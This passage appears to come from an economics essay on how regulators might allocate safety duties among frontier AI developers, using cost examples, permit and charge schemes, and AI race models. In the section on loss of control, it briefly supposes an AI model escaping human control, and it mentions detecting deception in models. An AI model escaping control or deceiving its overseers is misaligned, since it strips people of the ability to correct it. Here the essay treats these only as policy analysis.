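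How far the regulator should cut the high-cost developer's work depends on the cost of public money. If the rent were a costless transfer, the regulator would buy the full 9 units. If raising a dollar costs society $1.30, it should buy about 8.1, and if it cares only about its own spending, it should buy 6. The low-cost developer removes 18 units in every case, because cutting its work would not reduce the rent.

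Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, derived the general rule for a regulator that values a dollar of profit for the firm less than a dollar for consumers. The regulator should treat a high-cost firm's costs as higher than they are, by a margin that reflects how much rent that firm's contract creates for lower-cost firms. Spulber (1988) extended this analysis to polluting industries in *Optimal Environmental Regulation under Asymmetric Information*. A regulator may be unable to achieve the outcome it would choose with full information if the gains from regulation are too small to cover the firms' information rents.

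Full honesty may not be worth paying for. *Little Green Lies* (Munro, 2016) considers polluters that can get away with some false reports but not others, depending on the facts. Its numerical examples suggest that schemes which tolerate some dishonesty often do better than truthful ones, particularly where the truthful scheme would involve high information rents. Frontier developers may be in this position once evaluators work inside them. A company could still misstate its estimate of what a delay would cost, but it could hardly claim to have 500 safety engineers if it had 50.

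### Using rivals' costs as a check

Developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and face similar technical problems. If their costs are similar, each developer's costs are evidence about the others' costs.

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that a regulator base what a firm may earn on the costs of comparable firms instead of its own. For example, the regulator might require 10 units of safety from every developer and pay each one the average of what the others spent. A developer that inflates its costs then raises its rivals' payments but not its own. It also has an incentive to find cheaper methods, because it keeps the savings. If the developers are identical, each payment exactly covers the cost, and the information rent disappears.

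The three developers in the example differ greatly. A spends 50 on its 10 units and would receive 200, while C spends 300 and would receive only 75. Shleifer's remedy is to use a statistical regression to adjust the comparison for characteristics that the regulator can observe. There may be hundreds of electricity companies or hospitals to compare, but with five or six frontier developers, the regulator can't estimate the effect of more than one or two characteristics, and the important ones (such as how much of a company's research its own models do) are hard to observe. The developers are also few enough that they could agree to inflate their costs together.

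Crémer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that this also works when costs are correlated but not identical, because the regulator can use side bets to take back nearly all the rent. For example, two developers might each have a c of either 1 or 2, with costs that match 80% of the time. As in the earlier example, a low-cost developer would gain 40.5 by claiming a high cost. The regulator now requires that a developer reporting a high cost receive 13.5 if the other also reports a high cost, but pay 54 if the other reports a low cost.

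An honest high-cost developer expects to break even on this bet, since 0.8 × 13.5 equals 0.2 × 54. A low-cost developer that lies expects to lose 40.5, because its rival will report a low cost 80% of the time. This expected loss cancels what it would gain by lying, so the regulator doesn't have to leave it any rent.

The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets must be. If the costs matched only 51% of the time, the developer would have to win or lose about 1,000 on the bet to remove the same gain of 40.5. Even in the 80% case, an honest high-cost developer pays 54 one time in five. A company with limited cash might not survive such a loss, and one that dislikes risk would demand compensation. The regulator also has to know the correlation, which it could only guess for a technology that changes every few months. This seems far-fetched as a practical proposal, but the theorem shows that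 privately known costs are less of an obstacle when rivals have more in common.

### An auction for compliance

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme specifically for AI developers. The regulator sets a minimum compliance score for models. Each developer decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its model, and the regulator rejects any model below the minimum. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair. This is an *all-pay auction* because the losers can't recover what they spent.

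With a plain minimum, a developer spends just enough to pass. Call that amount p. The premium changes the calculation. Let v be what the premium is worth to a particular developer, let f be the density of v among its competitors, and let β(v) be the equilibrium amount spent. A developer that bids as if its v were slightly higher improves its chance of winning at the rate f(v), which is worth v × f(v) to it. In equilibrium this must equal the extra spending, so β′(v) = v f(v), and

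β(v) = p + the integral of z f(z) from 0 to v.

Every developer that values the premium therefore spends more than p, the minimum cost of passing. Bornstein and colleagues scale all values to between 0 and 1 and work out the case where they are uniformly distributed. If passing costs 0.5 and a developer values the premium at 0.2, the developer spends about 0.555, or 11% more than the minimum.

In simulations, the auction raised spending on compliance by as much as 20% over a plain minimum, and participation by as much as 15%. These figures come from evaluating the model's own formulas, so they check the algebra but are little evidence of how companies would behave. The comparison also omits the cost of the premium. Developers take part more often when the regulator offers them something extra, and a regulator might have achieved as much by spending the same money another way. The formula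 is also approximate, because it assumes that every developer whose total value exceeds the cost of passing will enter, although some would lose by entering.

In the only experiment with real models, Bornstein and colleagues tested whether more compliance costs more. They trained image classifiers on sets of faces in which the minority group made up between 5% and 50% of the data. A measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.6 to 9.4 as the minority share rose. This supports the assumption that better compliance requires more spending, at least for one kind of fairness, but the experiment is far removed from catastrophic risk.

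The scheme also addresses a different problem from A, B and C, because all developers have the same compliance cost function and their private information is how much they value deployment and the premium. The developers that value the premium most do the most safety work, regardless of how good they are at it. If every developer has the same rising marginal costs, a given total of safety work costs least when they share it equally, so the auction's unequal bids make it more expensive. The auction is meant to push developers beyond the minimum. A revised version, which cites reports from December 2025, covers repeated auctions in which developers can resubmit a model, and it keeps the same bid formula.

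### When developers disagree about the risk

A developer may also have private views about how dangerous its model is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. It can release a model to everyone at once, or test it on a limited number of users before deciding. The harm falls on people other than the user, and the developer ignores most or all of it unless the regulator intervenes.

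Suppose each licence is worth 6 to its user, who pays that price. Society expects each licence to cause 8 in harm to others, while the developer expects 3. If the regulator charges the developer for the harm that occurs, the developer expects to make 3 on each licence and releases the model, while society expects a net loss of 2 on each. The charge would work if both held the same beliefs, but the developer expects less harm than society does and therefore expects a smaller charge.

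The regulator could instead charge the 8 in advance. That prevents the release, but the developer will still run too large a test. It believes the test will probably show that the model is safe, so it sees more value in testing than society does. In the model, the number of users in the test is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ.

Here N is the population, κ is the number of users that makes the test certain to be informative, and α, which is below 1, governs how quickly smaller tests become informative. Λ is the expected gain from the information divided by the expected cost of exposing one more user. If α is ½, a developer that expects twice the gain will test on four times as many users.

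A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs. The correct tax is higher for an optimist, so developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are. When beliefs are private, a regulator limited to a flat tax per licence has to set it for the average developer, so the test will be the wrong size for most of them.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control does better. The regulator caps the number of users in the test, calculating the cap from the formula with its own beliefs, and then approves or forbids a full release based on the results. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each one tests with as many users as the cap allows, and the regulator never has to find out what the developer believes. If a release can't be reversed, testing has no value, and the regulator should allow only models whose expected benefits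 exceed their expected harm.

The comparison is with a flat tax. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the cap would achieve the same result, but it would in effect be a cap. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that Gans (2025), using a model without private beliefs, reached the opposite conclusion about taxes set in advance.

"Best" in this model means best according to the regulator's beliefs. The scheme does not use the developer's knowledge, and if the regulator is too pessimistic, the cap and the approval rule will keep useful models off the market. The model also has only one developer. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, cites a result by Callander and Li that is relevant to several developers. When firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, more competition makes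 it harder to get reliable information from them. Rivals may therefore be less useful as a check on claims about harm than on claims about cost.

The cap works without honest reports because the best size for the test doesn't depend on anything only the developer knows. In this model, a developer's optimism affects what it wants to do but not what it should do. Compliance costs are different, because a developer's low cost is a reason for it to do more of the work. The argument for a uniform limit is therefore much stronger when developers and regulators disagree about danger than when developers have different compliance costs.

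## How the developers' risks add up

A uniform standard wastes money in the three-developer example because A could do some of C's work more cheaply. This holds only if A's safety effort can substitute for C's. The 30-unit target builds in that assumption, because a unit counts the same whichever developer removes it.

When developers' risks are small and independent, the combined risk is close to their sum. Suppose three developers have 1%, 2% and 3% chances of causing a catastrophe this year, and what happens at one does not affect the others. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 94.11%, so the combined risk is 5.89%, just under the 6% sum. Cutting the first developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the combined risk by 0.95 points, and the same cut to the third developer's risk lowers it by 0.97 points.

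The approximation gets worse as the risks grow. If three developers have independent risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, the combined risk is 49.6%, well below the sum of 60%. A one-point change in the first developer's risk changes the combined risk by 0.56 points, compared with 0.72 points for the third. Measuring each developer's risk p as −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, solves this problem because independent risks of any size then add up exactly.

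No such change helps if the risks are connected. Developers that train similar models in similar ways may share a flaw. In the extreme case, any circumstances that cause a catastrophe at a safer developer also cause one at every less safe developer. The combined risk is then 3%, the risk of the least safe developer, and the other two cannot lower it.

### When one developer is more dangerous

Even independent risks may need different weights. Suppose C's models are the most dangerous, so that each unit C removes counts three times. The regulator wants a weighted total of 30:

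s_A + s_B + 3s_C = 30.

Let wᵢ be developer i's weight. A dollar should now buy the same amount of weighted safety everywhere, so marginal cost divided by weight must be equal across developers:

C′ᵢ(sᵢ) = μwᵢ.

With the original cost functions, A removes μ units, B removes μ/2 and C removes 3μ/6 = μ/2. The weighted total is 3μ, which must equal 30, so μ is 10. A therefore removes 10 units, and B and C remove 5 each. Their costs are 50, 25 and 75, or 150 in total.

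A uniform standard reaches the same target by having each developer remove 6 units, at a total cost of 162. A uniform price must be set at 15 to reach it. A then removes 15 units, B removes 7.5 and C removes 2.5, at a total cost of 187.5. The standard costs less here because the price shifts safety work away from C, which has the highest costs but is also the most dangerous, so its safety work does the most good.

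The result depends on which developers are dangerous, as other weights show. The target is 30 weighted units in every case, so costs can be compared only within a row.

| Weights of A, B and C | Least cost | Uniform standard | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 270 | 450 | 270 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 150 | 162 | 187.5 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 47 | 162 | 56 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 50 | 50 | 83 |

If only C's weight changes, the standard becomes cheaper than the price once that weight passes about 2.4. When danger is exactly proportional to cost, as in the last row, the standard is the least-cost rule.

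In frontier AI, the developers with the highest compliance costs could plausibly also be the most dangerous, because a developer loses the most by waiting when it is closest to self-improvement. But compliance costs can also be high for other reasons. A small company with few security engineers may find safety expensive even though its models are weak, and a uniform standard would then be wasteful.

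### Charges in proportion to danger

The regulator can meet the condition C′ᵢ(sᵢ) = μwᵢ by charging each developer tᵢ = μwᵢ for every unit of risk it leaves in place, because a developer will reduce risk until its marginal cost reaches the charge. A and B pay 10 per unit and C pays 30. They remove 10, 5 and 5 units of risk, respectively, without telling the regulator what safety costs them.

Permits can do the same. The regulator issues 70 permits and requires C to hold three for each unit of risk, while A and B need only one. The permit price settles at 10. A or B must remove three more units of risk for C to leave one more in place.

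One-for-one trading would be dangerous here. If the developers each started at the standard of 6 units and traded freely, they would remove 10.8, 5.4 and 1.8 units. Their costs would fall from 162 to 97, but weighted safety would fall from 30 to 21.6.

Montgomery's permits for each place are the general form of this solution, and the weighted example has only one place. An AI regulator might need several "places", one for each kind of harm, because the developer with the greatest cyberattack risk might not also have the greatest biological risk. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, looked for something simpler. In a 2007 draft, they call location-specific permits impractical, partly because a firm would have to understand how its emissions interact with the weather and with other firms' emissions. They prefer fixed exchange rates, under which firms in effect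 trade damage instead of tons.

They used a computer model of American air pollution to find the rates. They added one ton of a pollutant at one source, recalculated the damage to the whole country, and repeated this about 60,000 times, covering six pollutants and nearly 10,000 sources. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that offsetting one ton of sulphur dioxide emitted in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City, would require removing 50 tons in rural Klamath County, Oregon.

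The published paper estimates that such exchange rates would save between $310 million and $940 million a year in the sulphur dioxide market, though a 2012 correction updated its mortality rates. Chan and colleagues estimated that the market itself had saved $200 million compared with a uniform limit. If these estimates are roughly right, accounting for where pollution does harm would save more than letting plants trade did.

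Fraas and Lutter (2012), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a comment on the proposal, objected that some of the damage estimates for nitrogen oxides were negative, meaning that an extra ton appeared to reduce total damage in many urban counties. Exchange rates make little sense for such sources. They concluded that damage estimates for individual sources were not ready for use in regulation.

AI regulators have much less information. They have no model that shows how much the chance of catastrophe changes when one company leaves another unit of risk in place. The nearest thing to weights in current law is California's act, which sets a developer's duties by its training compute and revenue, and these are only rough guides to danger.

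Using the wrong weight for C's risk can waste as much money as using none. If C is three times as dangerous as the others and the regulator sets a uniform price, the developers spend 25% more than necessary. If C is no more dangerous but the regulator charges it three times as much, reaching 30 units costs 337.5 instead of 270, also 25% more than necessary. A regulator that is unsure whether the right weight is 1 or 3 can limit the possible waste by choosing a weight in between.

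Even accurate risk weights may not be the best exchange rates for permits when the regulator doesn't know the developers' costs. Holland and Yates (2015), in *Optimal trading ratios for pollution permit markets*, show that rates based on damage are generally not optimal in that case, even if every source is equally harmful. Suppose a developer with unusually uncertain costs needs fewer permits per unit of risk than its rivals. When its costs jump, it buys permits from them, and each permit lets it leave more risk in place than the seller must remove. Total risk then rises when the developer's safety costs are high and falls when they are low, instead of staying fixed. In Holland and Yates's simulation of a global carbon market, the gains from adjusting the rates this way ranged from substantial to trivial.

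Fowlie and Muller (2019), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, studied a large American permit market and found that ordinary trading could do better than damage-based trading if costs turned out higher than expected. A damage-based tax, however, did better than a uniform tax whatever the costs. This favours a danger-weighted charge over danger-weighted permits, except where damage rises so steeply that it is important to fix the total.

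### When the least safe developer sets the risk

With weights, A can still make up for C by doing more. That is impossible if each developer is like one link of a chain, and the chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, introduced this case to the theory of *public goods*, which benefit people whether or not they help to pay for them. The formal rule replaces the sum with a minimum:

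safety = the lowest of s_A, s_B and s_C.

Suppose the regulator wants safety of 10. Every developer must then remove at least 10 units, and anything beyond that is wasted. The uniform standard requires each developer to remove exactly 10, so its cost of 450 is the lowest possible. Trading so that the developers remove 18, 9 and 3 units would save 180, but it would lower safety from 10 to 3.

Reaching 10 with a uniform price costs 900, twice as much as with the standard. The price must rise to 60 before C removes 10 units, and at that price A and B each remove all 20 of theirs. Separate charges of 10, 20 and 60 for A, B and C would work, but the regulator could set them only if it knew each developer's costs.

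Private knowledge of costs therefore does much less damage in this case. When the regulator can't use money and treats developers alike, equal duties are the only rule that leads developers to report their costs honestly, and here they also have the lowest total cost. The regulator still needs to know the developers' combined costs to choose how much safety to require. Going from 10 to 11 units of safety requires one more unit from every developer, at marginal costs of 10, 20 and 60, so the increase costs about 90 in total.

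If C's business is worth less to society than the 300 it must spend to reach 10, the cheapest solution is for C to stop. The lowest effort would then be A's or B's. A standard achieves this if C must pay its full compliance cost and closes when it can't afford to, though C's profits may be a poor measure of its value to others.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares legal rules for two parties whose joint system fails if either is careless. Strict liability makes one party compensate the other for any failure. The compensated party then has no reason to take care, even though safety requires care from both. A negligence rule works better. Courts enforce a uniform standard of due care, and a party pays compensation only if it falls short. If one party meets the standard, each unit of care the other adds, up to that level, saves it more in expected losses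 and compensation than it spends. Care beyond that level doesn't improve safety, so neither party exceeds it.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short by less in weakest-link cases than in additive ones, since nobody can rely on others being more careful. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. But when costs are private, even the best equilibrium is inefficient, as Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*. These results also assume that the participants want the public good for themselves, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders.

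The problem grows with the number of developers. Varian shows that if contributors' costs vary at random, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more contributors join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. An additive system becomes more reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone with very low costs.

### When one developer's effort serves everyone

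Hirshleifer's opposite case is the *best shot*, in which safety equals the highest effort anyone makes. It arises when the community needs only one success and anyone might achieve it. Safety research comes close to this, because if A finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, B and C don't have to find it again.

Best-shot safety depends only on the best result, so A alone should do the work of reaching 10, at a cost of 50. A uniform standard would make B and C spend another 400 repeating that work. Paying every developer 10 per unit of safety would cost less than the standard, but equalizing marginal costs this way is the wrong goal here because B and C would still waste 33 on work that A's result made unnecessary.

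The regulator still has to find out which developer can do the research at the lowest cost. It could ask for bids and pay the lowest bidder the amount of the second-lowest bid. A would win and receive 100, B's cost for the same work. A has no reason to exaggerate its cost, since its bid affects only whether it wins. The government pays A 50 more than its cost, which is an information rent.

Left alone, developers do too little safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes this to the fact that competitors also benefit from the results and most of the cost comes up front. It suggests that the government require every AI company to insure through a *mutual*, an insurer the companies own together. This would in effect create a joint venture for safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommends joint safety research,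 to avoid a race to the bottom.

The best-shot description fits research imperfectly. Nobody knows in advance which idea will work, so several attempts can be worth funding. If two independent projects each have a 50% chance of success, running both raises the chance of at least one success to 75%. But the projects should try different approaches, and a uniform research requirement would not ensure that they do.

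One developer can do safety research for all, but a published method protects only the developers that use it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. A government might therefore fund the research centrally and use a standard or a charge to get developers to adopt the results.

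Sharing must also be selective. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that face a common danger. It distinguishes between publishing safety findings, publishing capability findings and enforcing a minimum of safety work because they have different effects. A rule requiring laboratories to publish all their research could spread dangerous capabilities along with the means of controlling them.

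### Which AI risks follow which rule

**Theft of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A thief who would settle for any highly capable model will attack the company that is easiest to break into, so extra security at A does not stop a thief who can break into C. This supports the weakest-link rule. The argument weakens if the models differ in capability, because a foreign intelligence service may want only the best one, and then the leader's security matters most. If different thieves target different companies, the risks are roughly additive.

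*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, observes that a developer that secures its weights bears a direct competitive cost while society receives the benefit. This is a reason for regulation under any of these rules, but it doesn't show which rule applies.

**Misuse of the least guarded model.** If one chatbot refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can try another. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, others might still release dangerous capabilities. The weakest-link rule fits best when users can easily switch between about equally capable models, and less well when the least guarded model is much less useful for the crime or when people misuse whatever model they already have.

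If the regulator has no authority over the weakest link, a strict standard may achieve little. Suppose a fourth developer abroad offers an equally capable model and removes only 3 units of risk. Requiring 10 units from A, B and C costs 450 but gives no more safety than requiring 3, which costs 40.5. This is an argument for international coverage, or for spending the money on defences that work whichever model a criminal uses.

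**Loss of control.** Each company trains and runs its own models, and a single model that escapes human control could cause a catastrophe. Careful work at A removes A's contribution to the danger, though C's model could still escape. The risks therefore roughly add up, with greater weight on the most capable models. If developers share the same flaws, the combined risk moves towards that of the least safe developer. The best-shot rule would apply only if defence is easier than attack and one developer has a trustworthy, very capable model in time to contain everyone else's. A regulator has no good reason to count on either condition, so weighted addition seems the best starting point.

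Most real risks will combine the additive and weakest-link cases. Suppose safety depends half on the average effort and half on the lowest, and the target is 10. In the least-cost allocation, A removes 14.5 units and B and C remove 9.1 each, at a total cost of 436. The uniform standard costs 450, only 3% more, while a uniform price costs 592. In this example the price is cheaper than the standard only if the lowest effort accounts for less than about a third of safety. A modest weakest-link element is therefore enough to reverse the ranking from the additive case, even when costs differ as much as A's and C's.

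### Safeguards that work only when complete

In all these examples, a developer's own effort reduces its risk smoothly, but some safeguards work only once that effort reaches a threshold. If a company secures nine of the ten routes by which a capable thief could reach its models, the thief will use the tenth. This threshold is different from a threshold in the total risk that society can survive.

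Suppose a developer's effort removes no risk unless it reaches 10 units, and the developers' remaining risks add up with equal weights. The regulator wants 20 units of risk removed. Equalising marginal costs would give efforts of 12 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, at a total cost of 120. But only A's effort reaches 10 units, so the developers would remove 12 units of risk, and B and C would spend 48 without reducing risk.

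The cheapest solution is for A and B to remove 10 units each and C none, which costs 150. Their marginal costs are 10 and 20, but moving a unit from B to A would make things worse because B's other nine units would then achieve nothing. The rule of equal marginal costs accounts only for small shifts, and here the regulator has to compare whole plans: A alone for 200, A and B for 150, or all three for at least 450. To compare them directly, the regulator must know roughly what each plan costs.

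A uniform charge can still lead to this solution if it applies to remaining risk rather than missing effort. At a charge just above 10, A and B each gain by completing their safeguards, while C would rather pay. But the total jumps from 10 units to 20 as the charge passes 10, so no charge produces a total of 15. A charge on missing effort would reward all three for partial safeguards that protect nobody.

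## When safety costs a developer its place in the race

So far, a developer's compliance cost has depended only on its own safety effort. In a race it also depends on what rivals do, because a developer that takes longer over safety may lose customers and investors to a competitor. Its compliance cost then has two parts. The *resource cost* is the staff, computing power and other resources that safety work uses up. The *loss of rank* is what the developer loses by falling behind, most of which its rivals gain.

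A uniform price makes developers equalise their private marginal costs, which include both parts. To use as few resources as possible, they should equalise only the resource part. Suppose A leads the industry and counts a private loss of 8 for each unit of risk it removes, on top of its resource cost, and that B and C gain whatever A loses. At a price of t, A stops at t − 8 units, B at t/2 and C at t/6. To remove 30 units, the regulator needs

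(t − 8) + t/2 + t/6 = 30, so t = 22.8.

A removes 14.8 units, B removes 11.4 and C removes 3.8. The total resource cost is 282.8, compared with 270 in the least-cost allocation. A's last unit uses 14.8 in resources, while B's and C's use 22.8 each, so shifting some removal back to A would lower the total. A permit market leads to the same result, with permits trading at 22.8.

The waste here is modest. If A's private loss is L per unit, the resource cost under the price is 270 + 0.2L², which exceeds the uniform standard's 450 only if L is above 30. A loss that affects every developer equally causes no waste. If B and C also lost 8 per unit, the price would have to rise to 26, but the efforts would again be 18, 9 and 3. The price causes waste only when some developers have more rank to lose than others. That is likely in AI, because a leader with a rival close behind risks more by slowing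 down than a company with nobody near it.

A regulator could correct the error by charging A 26 and the others 18, but it would have to know A's loss, which A would hide to avoid the higher charge. The truthful mechanisms don't solve this, because an honest report of A's private cost includes the loss of 8. If A is more careful than the rival that overtakes it, society loses too. A's loss of rank is then not a pure transfer, and the regulator should count part of the 8.

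### The same step taken alone and together

How much rank a developer loses depends on what its rivals do. Suppose each developer loses 8 in rank for each unit of effort above its rivals' average and gains 8 for each unit below it. If A alone removes 10 units, it loses 50 in resources and 80 in rank. If a uniform standard makes all three developers remove 10 units, their ranks don't change and A loses only the 50 in resources. B's total loss is 180 if it acts alone and 100 under the standard, and C's is 380 alone and 300 under the standard.

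A charge of 26 would produce the least-cost allocation in this case. But A, which does the most safety work, would lose 96 in rank, while B would gain 12 and C 84. A leader with low safety costs may therefore prefer a standard, even though a charge would save resources overall.

Much of the formal work on AI races follows the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The parameter e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

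Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses s = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither gains an advantage by cutting safety, because both cut it equally and the more capable team wins, as it would if both were fully safe. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If one team alone chose full safety, it would win only one time in eight, and its expected payoff would halve to 0.125. If a rule required full safety from both, each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5.

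Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the size of this effect in a scenario with three developers. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, with 5% fixed for safety research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the payoffs of all three. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5.

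If one developer alone delays by another month, its expected payoff falls by about 0.25% because the payoff comes later, and by about 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. The developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, so it accepts the delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe) by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. When a rule slows all three developers together, their odds of winning don't change and between them they count the whole danger, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

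When the three developers race, each spends 50% of its compute on capability research, the race lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, the same as at full speed in Gan's single-developer model. The common limit that is best for the three jointly almost stops this research, allowing it 0.06% of compute. The same progress then takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If one developer adopts that limit alone, its rivals only cut their share of compute for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Acting alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common limit would.

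These figures are not evidence that competition between real developers is this strong. Gan chose the value of a head start so that the developers in the model would put 50% of their compute into research. The model also leaves out the revenue they earn from customers during the race. If the chance of catastrophe in the race were 25% instead of 75%, the common limit would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

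Even a rule that binds every developer can change their order in the race. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and must wait 60 days on reaching a certain level, and the follower must do the same. The follower catches up while the leader waits, and may use that time to win over customers or copy the leader's methods. The two-month gap returns when the follower waits in turn. If only the first developer to reach the level has to wait, the leader permanently loses its lead. With three developers and Gan's assumptions, a two-month head start raises the leader's chance of the prize from 33% to about 37%, so losing it matters little. It would matter far more in a market where the first to arrive takes nearly everything.

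### When developers would hold back without a rule

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react to the others, whereas real developers watch their rivals and adjust. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms that can react to each other would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, but both firms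 earn more if they advance together.

The firms can either race at full speed or *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Suppose that racing would increase both firms' profits by 4% a month and that safety advances a quarter as fast as the firms can. Pacing then increases profits by 1% a month. If the two firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold, both prefer joint pacing to joint racing when the monthly hazard from racing is above 3%. In symbols, the condition is

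λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the hazard, averaged in a suitable way over the race, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the growth in profits when both race.

Firms may race even when they would all prefer pacing. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When it is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria, so two firms may race because each expects the other to, although both would do better by pacing. In this middle range, a regulator may only need to convince each firm that the other will hold back. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, but even safety progress close to the firms' top speed doesn't rule out racing.

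In this model, a rival can also catch up with the leader. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The firm that is ahead advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. It accepts losing its lead because going further would put its profits at too much risk.

The firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so they may race at a level of risk that society would find far too high. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted some of this wider harm. Voluntary restraint is least likely among developers that think the danger is small, so a binding rule would matter most for them.

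The two models give opposite results on secrecy. With two teams and μ and e equal to 1, Armstrong and colleagues get a 50% chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability and 67% when every team knows them all. The risk rises because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating on a shared slowdown.

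The difference comes from whether firms can respond to each other. When firms choose only once, a team can use information only to judge how hard it has to compete. When they choose repeatedly, each firm can also use it to make its own restraint depend on the other's. Frontier developers release models every few months and track each other closely, so their situation seems closer to the repeated case. That favours rules under which developers reveal what their internal models can do.

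### What happens with more developers

More competitors usually make these races more dangerous. In the no-information case of Armstrong and colleagues, again with μ and e equal to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

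Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level.) Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts a larger share of it to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

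A developer may stay in such a race because leaving wouldn't protect it from a catastrophe. Suppose five developers have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, a catastrophe would cost each of them 60, and the chance of one is 60%. Each can expect 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 60 = −28. If one developer left and the chance of catastrophe fell to 57%, that developer would expect −34. It therefore stays in, though all five would be better off if nobody raced.

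This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and keep investing. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The same model implies that a firm can gain from a credible promise to move slowly, since its rivals then slow down too. That is more hopeful than Gan's result, where one developer's restraint achieves only a quarter of the possible reduction. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up in response to a small step if the prize is not large compared with the rest of their business.

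According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. When there are few competitors, firms can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, so a uniform cap on compute could make a small industry less safe.

### Paying the charge and racing on

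If the prize for winning is large enough, developers may pay a charge on risk and keep racing. Suppose the loss of rank for each unit of risk removed is 8 for all three developers, and the regulator sets the charge at 26 per unit. Together they remove 30 units. If the prize grows and the loss rises to 20, each developer behaves as if the charge were 6, and they remove 6, 3 and 1 units, or 10 in total. Once the loss reaches 26, they remove nothing, so all 60 units of risk remain and each developer pays 520 in charges.

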